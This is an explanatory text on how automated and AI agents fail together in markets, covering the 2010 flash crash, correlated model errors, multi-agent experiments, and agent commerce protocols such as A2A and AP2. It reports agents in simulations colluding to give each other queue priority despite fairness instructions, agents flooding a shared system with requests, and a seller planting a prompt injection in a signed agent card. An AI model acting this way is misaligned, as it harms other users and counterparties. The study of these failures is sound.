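Two rules of this kind push prices up whenever the product of their multipliers is above 1. If both sellers had used 0.9983, the price would have fallen by about a third of a percent each round. Neither seller could calculate the product without knowing the other's rule, but a $200 price ceiling in either program would have stopped the climb.

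### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The same kind of problem can affect a whole market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, was already down more than 300 points amid worries about Greek debt. From 2:42 p.m. it lost about 600 more in five minutes, and at its lowest it was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent. It regained most of the sudden drop within twenty minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) notes that no fundamental news explains the sudden fall and recovery.

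The official account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, the American regulators for futures and shares. It begins at 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund company, now known to be Waddell & Reed, started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its investments against a further fall in prices. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

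The sale was handled by a program set to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, its target for the next would be 900. This looks cautious, because a busy market can usually absorb more sales.

Some of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and seldom hold anything for long. Within minutes they were selling the contracts again, often to each other. Such trading raises the volume without adding buyers who want to keep the contracts. If it raises the volume from 10,000 to 40,000 contracts a minute, for example, the fund's program sells 3,600 a minute instead of 900, even though lasting demand has not grown.

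Between 2:41 and the end of 2:44, the E-mini fell about 3 percent. Soon afterwards, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts in fourteen seconds, about half of the total volume in that time, but their combined net purchases were only about 200 contracts. The staffs compared this to a game of hot potato.

Share prices fell too, partly because of *arbitrageurs*, traders who buy in one market and sell in another when prices drift apart. They bought the cheap futures and sold equivalent amounts of shares, including shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The fund's price also fell about 3 percent.

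At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Some of the selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

Many individual shares were still falling. Automated systems had paused because of the abnormal prices, and many firms then traded less or left the market. Firms that usually filled small investors' orders from their own holdings sent most of those orders to the exchanges. For some orders to sell at the best available price, the only bid left was a *stub quote*, a placeholder of perhaps one cent that its owner never expected anyone to accept. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had begun to recover, according to a timeline from CME Group, which runs the futures exchange. By 3:00 most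 shares were back near their normal prices.

The exchanges cancelled only trades that were more than 60 percent away from a reference price. An investor who sold a $40 share for a cent got the share back, but one who sold at $20 bore the loss.

### The argument over the cause

The exchange's operator objected to the official account within a day. The fund's 75,000 contracts made up 1.3 percent of that day's E-mini trading, and its selling accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the worst three and a half minutes. The fund sold more than half of the contracts while the market was rising. These figures make it hard to blame the fund alone, but it may still have contributed, because a modest sale can move the price a long way when few buyers remain.

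High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), which shares its main title with the paper by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, examined records of individual E-mini trades. It concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by taking the available offers ahead of slower participants. In the journal version, Kirilenko and colleagues report that these traders' pattern did not change when prices fell. They traded as they had on the previous three days, when no crash followed, so a regulator watching them that week might have found nothing alarming.

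In 2015 the American government charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house near Heathrow Airport, with *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The regulators' complaint, quoted in Nautilus, alleged that his activity "directly contributed" to the crash. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud, but the plea does not settle whether his orders caused the crash.

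Aldrich and colleagues think this highly unlikely. Their study analyzed trading by the millisecond, and one of them had been an SEC commissioner, according to Fortune (2016). They blame the state of the market combined with a large, badly executed sell order, according to *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, which is close to the official account.

Another explanation is that no single participant caused the crash. Themis Trading, a brokerage, quotes research by the finance professor Albert Menkveld that describes the crash as "the product of agent interaction", where an agent can be any trader. This explanation seems to fit best, because the fund's order was large but legal, the high-frequency traders behaved as usual, and Sarao had been trading in a similar way since 2009. Such events also predate high-frequency trading. Gao and Mizrach studied American shares from 1993 to 2011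 and found breakdowns in market quality in every year.

### Feedback, contagion and speed

*Feedback* occurs when an agent's action changes the conditions it will respond to next. Each bookseller's pricing rule responded to the other's price, so a change in one price led to changes in both. In the flash crash, the fund's program sold to traders whose reselling raised the volume, and the higher volume made the program sell faster. In both cases, the people who set up a program had treated the price or volume it responded to as outside information, although the program was helping to produce it.

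*Contagion* carries a failure to agents that had no part in the original transaction. Arbitrage carried the fall from futures to shares, although on most days it keeps prices in line. In a network of contracts, the link might be a missed delivery. Suppose each firm that defaults has k trading partners, and each partner defaults as a result with probability p. Every default then causes R = kp more on average. If R is below 1 and the network is large, the expected total, including the original default, is

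1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R).

With ten partners (k) and a 5 percent chance that a default brings down each one (p), R is 0.5 and the expected total is two defaults, including the first. Raising p to 9 percent raises the total to ten. At 10 percent the sum no longer converges, and one default could spread through much of the network. So p may look small and almost unchanged while the danger to the whole network grows several times over. Agents that make it easier to deal with more partners would raise k, and agents that promise too much could raise p.

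People can intervene only if the interaction is slow enough. The two programs raised the book's price once a day, and a person eventually noticed. If they had repriced once a second, the price would have gone from $50 to $23.7 million in 55 seconds. Nobody can find the cause and call the other seller in that time, so the safeguard has to be automatic, like the five-second trading halt in Chicago.

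A halt can fail if it covers only part of the market. The New York Stock Exchange switched Accenture's shares to a slower form of trading at 2:46:10, but CME Group explains that orders went to other trading venues, some of which may have had fewer buyers. Accenture's shares traded at one cent 104 seconds later. Regulators then began testing a rule that halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved more than 10 percent within five minutes.

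Language-model agents usually take seconds or minutes to write an offer, so people have more time to react to a negotiation between them than to a futures market. But these agents can write programs that act much faster than they do, and agents in one of Anthropic's experiments wrote such programs.

### Ten agents with the same weakness

Failures can also coincide without spreading. Suppose ten firms use agents that each accept a harmful contract 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that five or more accept it together is

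Σ C(10, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k agents out of ten. This comes to about 6 in 100,000. If their errors are perfectly correlated, the agents all accept or all refuse, and the chance is 5 in 100, almost 800 times higher. A test of one agent at a time would not reveal this, because each still errs 5 percent of the time.

Real agents fall in between, since they receive different instructions and information. Suppose all ten agents copy one shared decision 10 percent of the time and err independently otherwise. The chance of five or more errors is about 5 in 1,000, still roughly 80 times what it would be if the agents always erred independently.

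Using several models reduces the danger only if there are enough of them. The table assumes that agents on the same model always make the same decision and that different models err independently.

| Models behind the ten agents | Five or more err | All ten err |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 5% | 5% |
| Two models, five agents each | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Five models, two agents each | 0.12% | 0.00003% |
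| Ten models | 0.006% | practically never |

Using two models instead of one makes it much less likely that everyone fails at once, but nearly twice as likely that at least half do. A second model therefore makes things worse for a factory that has to stop when it loses half its suppliers, but much better for a market that can survive on half.

### What groups of language-model agents have done

In an August 2026 study, Anthropic calls individual agents "low variance", meaning that they often act the same where people would differ. In one experiment, 30 agents on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them named their version of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in separate runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

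A shared name is harmless, but shared plans cause problems. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose to write either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can translate its own source code. Agents with similar projects hit similar failures even though they could have warned one another.

Similar choices also cause congestion. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other means of coordinating, they wrote background programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Asking more often helps an agent only if the others don't. If ten agents all go from one request a second to 30, each still makes a tenth of the requests, but the system has 30 times as many to process. Anthropic does not report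 how many jobs the system could have handled, so the figures don't show how much work the extra requests prevented.

The company expects agents in real use to vary more than these did, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on Claude. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

Communication can make a group converge on an error instead of correcting it. In another experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. Every agent knew the facts that favoured the worse option, but the facts that favoured the better option were split among them. In 400 trials per model, groups running on Mythos 5 picked the better option about 85 percent of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than random guessing. A single agent given all the facts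 was right almost every time.

Agents can also be too quick to believe each other. Anthropic had an agent choose routes from the reports of four scouts, one of whom sometimes lied. The agent wasn't warned about the lies, but it could have noticed that the reports conflicted. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy stayed near 85 percent with Mythos 5 and fell to 62 percent with the Sonnet models. A false claim could spread through a market if each agent that believes it passes it on. Telling agents to distrust everyone would be a poor remedy, because they would then also dismiss the one member of a group who has the decisive fact.

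In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of failures in 15 sets of simulations. They changed one feature of the interaction at a time, such as who could talk to whom or whether one agent had authority, and kept the agents' roles, instructions and objectives fixed.

Majorities swayed the final decision even when the moderator initially disagreed with them. When the researchers gave one agent the status of an authority, later agents dropped plans that met the required standards and adopted the authority's position. Each agent, without acting selfishly, treated the others' agreement as evidence, although the others might have agreed for the same reason.

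In other simulations, agents competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time and could pay a fee to move up the queue. Sometimes two agents in effect gave each other priority while the rest waited. Warnings and instructions to be fair often failed to prevent this when agents still gained from it and the rules didn't stop them. Huang and colleagues conclude that safeguards on individual agents cannot by themselves prevent these failures.

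The researchers repeated each test and call the failures frequent. But they built every simulation to look for a particular failure, so how often it occurred there is weak evidence of how often it would occur in commerce. The studies are better evidence about causes, because the agents' objectives stayed fixed while the set-up changed. Any differences in outcome that weren't due to chance must therefore have come from how the agents interacted.

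### Would a mixture of agents be steadier?

One objection is that these experiments leave out the variety of a real market. If agents run on many models and have different goals, such as profit or lower emissions, they should not all move in the same direction, because some would buy when others rushed to sell.

The flash crash offers some support for this. According to slides on the research by Kirilenko and colleagues, also called *The Flash Crash*, traders who saw an opportunity held the unwanted contracts in return for a huge discount, and then investors with longer-term aims stepped in and pushed prices up. The market recovered because these buyers had different aims from the traders who were passing contracts back and forth.

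However, the market had contained the same variety before the crash. The fund wanted protection, the high-frequency traders wanted small quick profits, and the arbitrageurs wanted prices to match. This variety did not help when many firms responded to the abnormal prices by leaving. Suppose a 1 percent fall leads some agents to sell 300 contracts and others to buy 400. The extra demand stops the fall. If half the buyers switch off their programs, the rest buy only 200 contracts against the 300 sold, and the fall continues. An agent steadies the market only if it reacts differently from the sellers and still has the money and permission to trade.

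The booksellers are a counterexample. Their price rose to $23.7 million because one wanted to be the cheapest and the other wanted to charge more than its rival. It would never have risen that high if each had undercut the other.

Agents built on different models may also be less independent than they look. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. These results come from test questions rather than negotiations, but a firm still cannot assume that a second supplier's model will catch what the first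 one misses.

Variety therefore helps against failures caused by identical choices, such as the flood of job requests, and it can weaken a cartel, as in the vending simulations. It is much less reliable against feedback, where the outcome depends on how the agents' rules interact. A buyer and a seller in a carbon negotiation have different objectives, but their agents could both accept the same false environmental certificate.

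### Failures on record and forecasts

Feedback and contagion between automated traders have caused trouble in real markets, but those traders were programs that followed fixed rules or calculated with numbers, not language models. Among language-model agents, conformity, congestion and misplaced trust have appeared only in experiments, mostly with copies of one model in situations the researchers designed. A market-wide failure that starts with a negotiation between such agents is still an extrapolation, as is the case of thousands of firms signing the same bad clause.

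Financial authorities have issued warnings based on similar reasoning. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, said AI could threaten financial stability through, among other things, reliance on a few technology providers and more correlated trading. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using advanced AI to trade might take similar positions and act alike under stress. It added that a model might learn that market turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. Both warnings described possible risks and were written before most of the agents in these experiments existed.

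The absence of a known case is only mildly reassuring. Companies have mostly described agents that negotiate with people, so there has been little opportunity for failures to spread from agent to agent. Such failures would also be hard to trace. The futures exchange had a record of every trade on 6 May 2010, yet the final findings were not released until 30 September, according to CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. When agents at many firms bargain by email, the records are scattered across those firms, and a firm that signs a bad contract can't easily find out how many others have signed the same one.

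## Shared protocols for agent-to-agent communication

When two firms' agents bargain by email, nobody else holds a record of the deal, and it can be unclear whether a sentence such as "$83,000 works for us" is a firm commitment. A shared protocol could define in advance which messages count as offers and who keeps the record. Computer scientists have designed protocols for software agents since 1980, and large technology companies now promote a new set for agents built on language models. The new protocols cover finding an agent, giving it work and letting it pay, but provide much less for bargaining.

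### From the contract net to FIPA

In 1980 the computer scientist Reid Smith described the *contract net*, a way for computers in a network to share out work. A computer with a task to give away announces it, along with a deadline and the abilities a bidder needs. Computers with spare capacity send bids, the first computer awards the task to the best bidder, and the winner reports the result. The computers all share a goal, so they have no reason to lie in a bid. In 1993 Tuomas Sandholm adapted the scheme for delivery companies, whose bids depended on what each extra delivery would cost them.

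The contract net fixed the order of messages. KQML, a language that researchers developed in the early 1990s with American military funding, labelled each message with its purpose, such as asking, telling or advertising a service. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, then published a similar language with 22 types of message. Several suited negotiation, including a call for proposals, a proposal, an acceptance and a rejection, and FIPA used these to define its own version of the contract net.

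Neither language saw much commercial use. Both defined messages partly by what the sender believed and intended. An agent that used FIPA's *inform* was supposed to believe its own statement, but Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that nobody outside the agent could check this. The two sides also needed a shared vocabulary for products and terms, which somebody had to write for each industry. Few firms had agents that could bargain, and firms already exchanged orders and invoices by simpler means, first as fixed electronic forms and later through ordinary web services.

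Language models can read product descriptions that nobody has formatted for them, which largely removes the need for agents to share a vocabulary. Agents still need a way to establish what a message commits its sender to.

### Agent2Agent and delegated work

Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A), now the best-known protocol for messages between agents, in April 2025. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for programmers, reduces it to four objects:

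- An *agent card* is a file, usually at a fixed address on the owner's website, that describes the agent's skills and how to reach it.
- A *task* is a piece of work that one agent gives another. It has an ID, a history and a state, such as "working" or "completed".
- A *message* carries text, files, links or structured data.
- An *artifact* is what the task produces, such as a report or a quotation.

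A2A complements the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which standardises how an agent connects to tools and data sources, such as a stock database.

Under A2A, agents do not see each other's models, memory or plans, which suits firms that want to hide their reservation values. Otherwise, A2A fits delegation better than bargaining. One agent is always the client, which requests work, and the other does the work and reports its status. The objects in Google Cloud's programming reference, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, have no dedicated field for an offer, a price or an acceptance. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses "negotiate" to mean agreeing on a format, such as text or files, or on a version of the protocol.

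Two firms could add the missing fields through an *extension*, a published add-on that an agent can require anyone who contacts it to use. A shared negotiation protocol might well take this form, since firms would not have to build a new system.

IBM merged its agent protocol into A2A in August 2025, and the first stable version of A2A followed in March 2026. On 17 August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and also hosts MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that over 150 organisations support A2A, about the same number that the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported in April.

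The number of supporters does not show how much they use the protocol or for what. In the foundation's most detailed example, Huawei's phone assistant Celia hands jobs to agents inside apps. Celia and those agents serve the same user and have no price to negotiate. The foundation also lists supply chains and financial services among the uses, but does not describe a negotiation in either.

Public bodies are working on related standards. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers security, identity and agents' ability to work together. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's basic standards, has a group working on how automated visitors to websites can prove who they are. Neither effort is mainly about bargaining.

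### Protocols for checkout and payment

A firm that receives an order from an agent needs to know whether the agent is allowed to spend its user's money. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google launched in 2025, addresses this with *mandates*, digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. The signature lets anyone check who signed the record and whether it has changed since.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the seller that the agent may place a particular order, and a payment mandate shows the payment provider that the agent may pay for it. A user who is present approves the final order and signs both mandates. A user who will be away signs *open* mandates beforehand, with constraints such as a price limit, and the agent later signs *closed* mandates for one specific order.

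Ordinary code, rather than a language model, must check that the order meets the constraints. Such a check would have blocked the over-budget purchases that some agents made in *The Automated but Risky Game*. The user must also sign on a screen that no language model controls.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) covers both the purchase and the payment. Stripe created it with OpenAI and Meta, according to the company's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. An agent uses it to open a checkout with a seller, change its contents and complete it. OpenAI's *Key concepts* explains that OpenAI requests a one-time payment token with a maximum amount and an expiry date. These limits reduce the damage if someone steals the token or the agent makes a mistake.

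ACP launched in September 2025 with Instant Checkout, a way to buy goods inside ChatGPT. According to *ACP Agentic Commerce Protocol Explained*, a page by the payments vendor Eco, OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout in March 2026 after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had used it. The protocol continued. If Eco's account is right, a standard was not enough to attract sellers.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) has the widest scope. The seller and the buyer's side each publish a profile of the features they support, and their systems use the ones they share. Shopify's *Agent profiles and UCP negotiation* calls this matching a negotiation, but it concerns features rather than prices. Salesforce's *Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) Integration* notes that the buyer's side may be an app, a procurement system or another business. UCP could therefore support purchases between firms, although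 Google was the first platform to use it with Salesforce's shops.

| Protocol | Main purpose | Version | Who runs or created it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | Giving work to another agent | 1.0 (March 2026) | Agentic AI Foundation |
| AP2 | Proving that an agent may buy and pay | 0.2 | Launched by Google |
| ACP | Checkout and payment through an agent | 17 April 2026 | Created by Stripe, OpenAI and Meta |
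| UCP | Shopping, from product search to order | 25 August 2026 | Council of Google, Shopify and Stripe |

These protocols can work together. UCP can use A2A to carry its messages, and AP2's designers made it compatible with UCP. ACP partly competes with UCP, but Stripe is involved in both.

### One order for crates, message by message

Suppose the grocer in the carbon example needs another batch of recycled crates, which cost the supplier $72,000 to make. The grocer's purchasing manager signs open mandates that allow one order of recycled crates, for at most $85,000, until Friday. The two firms use A2A to talk, UCP for the checkout and AP2 for the payment. This exchange is invented, but its steps follow the specifications:

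1. The buyer's agent downloads the supplier's agent card, checks its signature and finds that the supplier's agent can quote for crates.
2. It sends the quantity, material and delivery date as structured data. The supplier's system opens a task and returns the task's ID.
3. The supplier's agent quotes $86,000 and sets the task to "input required", which means that it is waiting for a reply.
4. The buyer's agent offers $80,000 under the same task ID and gives its reasons in prose.
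5. The supplier's agent proposes $83,000 if the grocer pays within 15 days.
6. The buyer's agent replies that $83,000 works for it. The supplier's agent returns a written quotation as an artifact and sets the task to "completed".
7. The buyer's agent opens a checkout. The supplier's system marks it "incomplete" until it has the delivery address, and then as ready. The checkout expires after six hours unless the supplier sets another deadline.
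8. The supplier signs the final order. The buyer's agent signs closed mandates for that order and sends the payment mandate to the grocer's payment provider, which checks the $85,000 limit and issues a credential.
9. The buyer's agent sends the credential and the checkout mandate to the supplier, whose system checks the order and starts the payment. Signed receipts then confirm both the order and the payment.

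The protocols help least at step 6. The reply omits payment within 15 days, so the agent may have accepted the whole proposal or only the price. The "completed" label means that the supplier's agent has finished its task, not that the firms have a contract.

The signed order in step 8 resolves this if both firms wait for it. But if the supplier buys recycled plastic right after step 6 and the grocer's agent lets the checkout expire, none of the three protocols determines who bears the loss.

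To withdraw an offer, the buyer's agent can ask to cancel the task, but the A2A specification does not guarantee that the cancellation will succeed. A completed task accepts no further messages, so an agent that wants to reopen the bargaining has to start a new task.

### What the protocols settle and what they leave open

| | Settled | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who signed a message or controls a web domain | Whether that firm is honest or solvent |
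| Authority | Whether an order meets the user's signed constraints | Whether the agent could have got a better deal |
| Format | Where text, files and data go in a message | What the text commits its sender to |
| Payment | Which order a payment belongs to | Whether the goods match their description |
| Stopping | When a mandate or checkout expires | How long to bargain before walking away |

The Universal Commerce Protocol specification requires a feature's name to match the web domain that publishes it. This identity check "guarantees provenance, not trust", so a supplier can still put a valid signature on a false claim that its crates contain recycled plastic.

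A signature does not make an agent card safe to read. The Agentic AI Foundation advises programmers to treat cards as untrusted input, because a card's text can be passed to the language model. A dishonest seller could put a prompt injection in its own card and sign it.

The protocols contain no rule for dividing the surplus. Orders at $80,000 and $83,000 would pass the same checks. AP2 would block an order at $86,000 because it exceeds the grocer's limit, whether or not the price is fair.

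Where the grocer states its limit can affect later negotiations. Under AP2, the seller checks the constraints in an open checkout mandate, so a limit of $85,000 there would reveal that the grocer would have paid $2,000 more. A seller that receives an order every month could use that figure in the next negotiation. The limit is safer in the payment mandate, which goes to payment companies rather than to the seller, though one of those companies works for the seller.

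AP2 also tries to stop an agent from using one authorisation twice. After presenting an open mandate, the agent may not present another until it receives a signed rejection, so it can ask several suppliers for quotes but commit to only one at a time. However, the specification also treats the agent as a potential attacker, and an agent under someone else's control might ignore the rule. The payment provider could enforce the rule more reliably, because it would process both payments.

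### The case for fixed types of offer

A negotiation protocol could add a few message types to this system, such as offer, acceptance, refusal and withdrawal, with rules on when each is binding. If an acceptance binds the grocer only when it repeats the full terms, the grocer's agent cannot agree to a price and overlook the payment date.

Common protocols also save work. Connecting each of 20 buyers to each of 30 suppliers takes 20 × 30 = 600 separate links, but only 20 + 30 = 50 connections if every firm supports one protocol. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) gives this saving as a main purpose of such protocols.

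However, the agents in Anthropic's Project Deal closed 186 deals in free text, without a fixed format for offers. Language models can also read one another's documents, so they need a common format less than the programs FIPA wrote standards for.

But misunderstandings in Project Deal were cheap and easy to correct, because the participants were colleagues in one office and the average item cost about $20. A misread payment date on an $83,000 order could cost more than the total value of all the sales in Project Deal. Firms can also label the few binding messages and leave the rest in prose, so that agents can still raise new issues.

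None of the experiments described so far had the same agents bargain over the same goods both in free text and with fixed message types. The Salesforce study comes closest. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession did not lead to more efficient deals. However, a check that made agents read their messages before ordering improved the results of group orders.

These two results suggest that structure helps agents more by forcing them to take steps they would otherwise skip than by prompting them to think more cleverly. The tasks were very different, so this is only a guess. If it is right, a negotiation protocol would prevent some mistakes without making agents better at finding good trades.

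### Promises that pay to keep

An agent gains from making a promise only if the other side believes it. In the MIT tournament, agents promised free cushions and websites that nobody would have to deliver. A shared protocol could make promises more credible by having agents sign their offers, which are then harder to deny than a line in an email, and by requiring a deposit that the sender loses if it breaks the promise.

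Signing a promise does not by itself make it worth keeping. At a price of $83,000, the supplier earns $11,000 on recycled crates and could save another $12,000 by secretly using conventional plastic. Suppose it pays a deposit of D dollars, and an inspector catches cheating with probability p. Leaving future orders aside, cheating is unprofitable only if

p × D ≥ 12,000.

If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the deposit must be at least $48,000 to deter cheating, which is more than four times the supplier's profit. Few suppliers would agree to that. If inspectors catch four in five, $15,000 is enough. A protocol can record the promise and hold the deposit, but much of the deterrent depends on the inspection, which happens in a warehouse, outside the protocol.

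Believable commitments can also prevent deals. A signed mandate with a $75,000 limit would let the grocer's agent prove that it cannot pay more. If the supplier responded with signed instructions never to sell below $85,000, both sides would lose a profitable sale, as with the false limits in the chair example. The grocer's manager can change the limit by signing a new mandate the next morning, but an agent that works overnight might not get another chance to make the deal.

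Under the conditions of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, no set of message types can guarantee that two agents complete every worthwhile sale. A good protocol can reduce losses from misunderstanding, but agents can still lose worthwhile sales by strategically withholding information.

### Identity, reputation and who writes the rules

If a firm can reliably recognise a supplier's agent, it can keep a record of whether that supplier kept its promises. The supplier may then stay honest to avoid losing future orders, even when inspections are rare. Signed agent cards make this recognition possible across different markets and software systems.

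But a new web domain costs only a few dollars, so a supplier with a bad record could return under a new name. Buyers could protect themselves by distrusting newcomers or demanding larger deposits from them, but both measures make it harder for an honest new supplier to compete with an established one.

The companies that write the standard may also gain from such barriers. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Announcements* (2026) list Google and Shopify as permanent members of its Governing Council. Stripe joined that council in April 2026, and in the same month Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined the protocol's 16-seat Tech Council. Google is also a founding member of the three newer councils, which cover food, lodging and payments.

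These companies could benefit without writing an openly unfair rule. Under UCP, the seller's system sets the status of the checkout. That is sensible for a shop, but in a negotiation it would let one side decide whether the other's reply was complete. A default that rewarded the fastest valid offer would favour large sellers with fast systems, especially if buyers' agents behaved like those in Microsoft's marketplace, which mostly took the first proposal.

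UCP's naming rule is a partial safeguard because it lets any company publish features under its own web domain without permission from a central registry. The Governing Council is also adding two elected seats. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that A2A's supporters include direct competitors, who would leave if one company controlled the protocol.

This probably protects large competitors from each other better than it protects a small crate supplier. The specialist councils consist of companies such as Booking.com, DoorDash and PayPal. Small merchants and shoppers can comment publicly on the specifications, but commenting takes time and expertise that a family-run hotel is unlikely to have.

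Competition between standards is another check, since firms unhappy with UCP could turn to ACP. But each additional standard reduces the savings from sharing one. PPC Land's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe join UCP Tech Council* describes Stripe as willing to work across competing platforms. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones.

### Records for auditors and for cartels

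AP2's mandates and receipts show what the user authorised, what the seller agreed to supply and who accepted the payment. In a dispute, anyone with the full set can check that the documents belong together and that nobody has altered them. A bad order would be easier to trace through these records than through emails scattered across many firms.

However, the records cover only the final order and the payment, not the bargaining that led to them. If a supplier's agent invented a rival bid to push up the price, the records would not show it. The A2A task history may contain the lie, but the specification lets the supplier's system limit how much of that history it returns, so the buyer would need to keep its own copy. AP2 also does not specify how long firms must keep records or how an investigator would obtain them.

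More complete records would help regulators, but a common channel could also help sellers collude. If every crate supplier posted its offers in one format on one board, each would notice a rival's price cut at once, which would make high prices easier to sustain. The danger can be even simpler. In the Eturas case, one message sent through a shared booking system reached many competing travel agencies.

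A protocol can keep offers private. A2A can carry messages between one buyer and one supplier, and both could keep signed copies that rivals never see. A competition authority could demand the copies if it suspected a cartel.

Private channels make it hard for buyers to tell whether they are paying more than others. Publishing average prices some weeks later would give buyers part of that information without helping sellers respond immediately to each price cut. It would do little against tacit collusion by sellers who can already see each other's retail prices.

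### Pauses and shared failures

A common protocol also lets designers build in limits on what agents can do. When a checkout has the status "requires escalation", the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Schema Reference* (2026) requires the seller to provide a link through which a person can take over. A2A tasks can pause for more input or permission, and AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the job allows.

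A negotiation protocol could end deadlocks by limiting the number of offers. A minimum time between offers would have slowed the agents that asked for a place in a queue 30 times a second. Such limits work better when all agents share them, because an agent that slows down alone loses its place to the others.

The strongest version would be a signal that halts all negotiations of a certain kind, like the five-second trading pause in Chicago during the flash crash. Someone would have to decide when to send it, and every agent would have to obey, because any that ignored it could keep trading while the others waited.

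The more agents depend on a common protocol, the more damage a fault in it can do. An error in the rules could make many firms' agents misread acceptances at once. A forged halt signal could stop thousands of honest deals. Even a routine update can cause requests to fail. A2A treats any request without a version number as version 0.3, so an agent that supports only version 1.0 will reject it.

An A2A agent can support two versions of the protocol at once and offer the same service through three technical channels, so a fault in one channel need not cut off its customers. Firms can also use programs from different developers to handle the messages. None of these measures helps if the protocol's definition of an acceptance is faulty, because every correct program would follow that definition.

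For most purchases, it is probably safer for each firm to set its own limits and use the protocol only to report that its agent has stopped. A badly set limit then mainly harms that firm and its partners. A market-wide halt makes more sense where losses can spread within seconds, but it would have to cover every place where the agents can trade, which the slowdown in Accenture's shares during the flash crash did not do.

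## Rules for agents that answer to different owners

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to a firm's controls when its agents deal with other companies' agents. The Australian government's industry department funded the work as a follow-up to the team's 2025 guide to agents inside one organisation.

### Where one owner's control ends

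The report classifies each deployment by whichever pair of interacting agents shares the least governance. Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls all the agents. Under *federated governance*, several organisations accept common rules, such as a marketplace's terms or a standing supply agreement. In *open environments*, agents interact without a common authority.

A firm can lose singular governance without noticing. This happens, for example, when a shop builds a customer-service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent of their own. The shop's agent is then talking to software that the shop has never tested and cannot switch off.

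| | One owner | Several owners, agreed rules | No shared rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a failure | The owner holds every log | Each firm holds part of the record | The other agent may have no verifiable identity |
| Controlling authority | The owner can revoke permissions and reverse actions | No firm can reverse a completed deal alone | No one can shut down agents everywhere |
| Watching for trouble | The owner can monitor the whole system | Each firm sees only its own agents | Messages may drift into forms people cannot read |
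| Testing | The owner can test all the agents together | A firm cannot copy its partner's agent into a test | The other agents are unknown and keep changing |

A common message format does not close these gaps. In one of the report's examples, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share a record with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer expects 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, while the supplier plans to send 18 crates on 3 July. Both sides' software would accept the record as valid.

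Some controls also stop working because a firm loses by adopting them alone. An agent that limits its use of a shared resource leaves more for rivals that don't. The incentive is worse with price-fixing, because the firm whose agent colludes usually profits while its customers pay higher prices. Reid and colleagues therefore place many controls in the common agreement or the shared infrastructure. These include joint tests, shared incident reports, logs that each firm signs, delays before a transaction takes effect, and automatic pauses when many agents act alike.

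The report presents these controls as options and makes no policy recommendations. It describes two approaches for open environments. A firm can restrict its agent to a few actions that do little harm, or let a more capable agent deal with others that follow the same voluntary standards for identity and reputation. The second approach requires a credential issuer that everyone trusts. Agents have no equivalent of Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites, and nobody has a reliable way to tell every possible counterparty that a credential is no longer valid.

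Much of this is anticipation, because few of the companies the team spoke with were deliberately connecting agents, even internally. The framework helps identify who could act on a risk, but it doesn't show how common each failure will be or which control works best.

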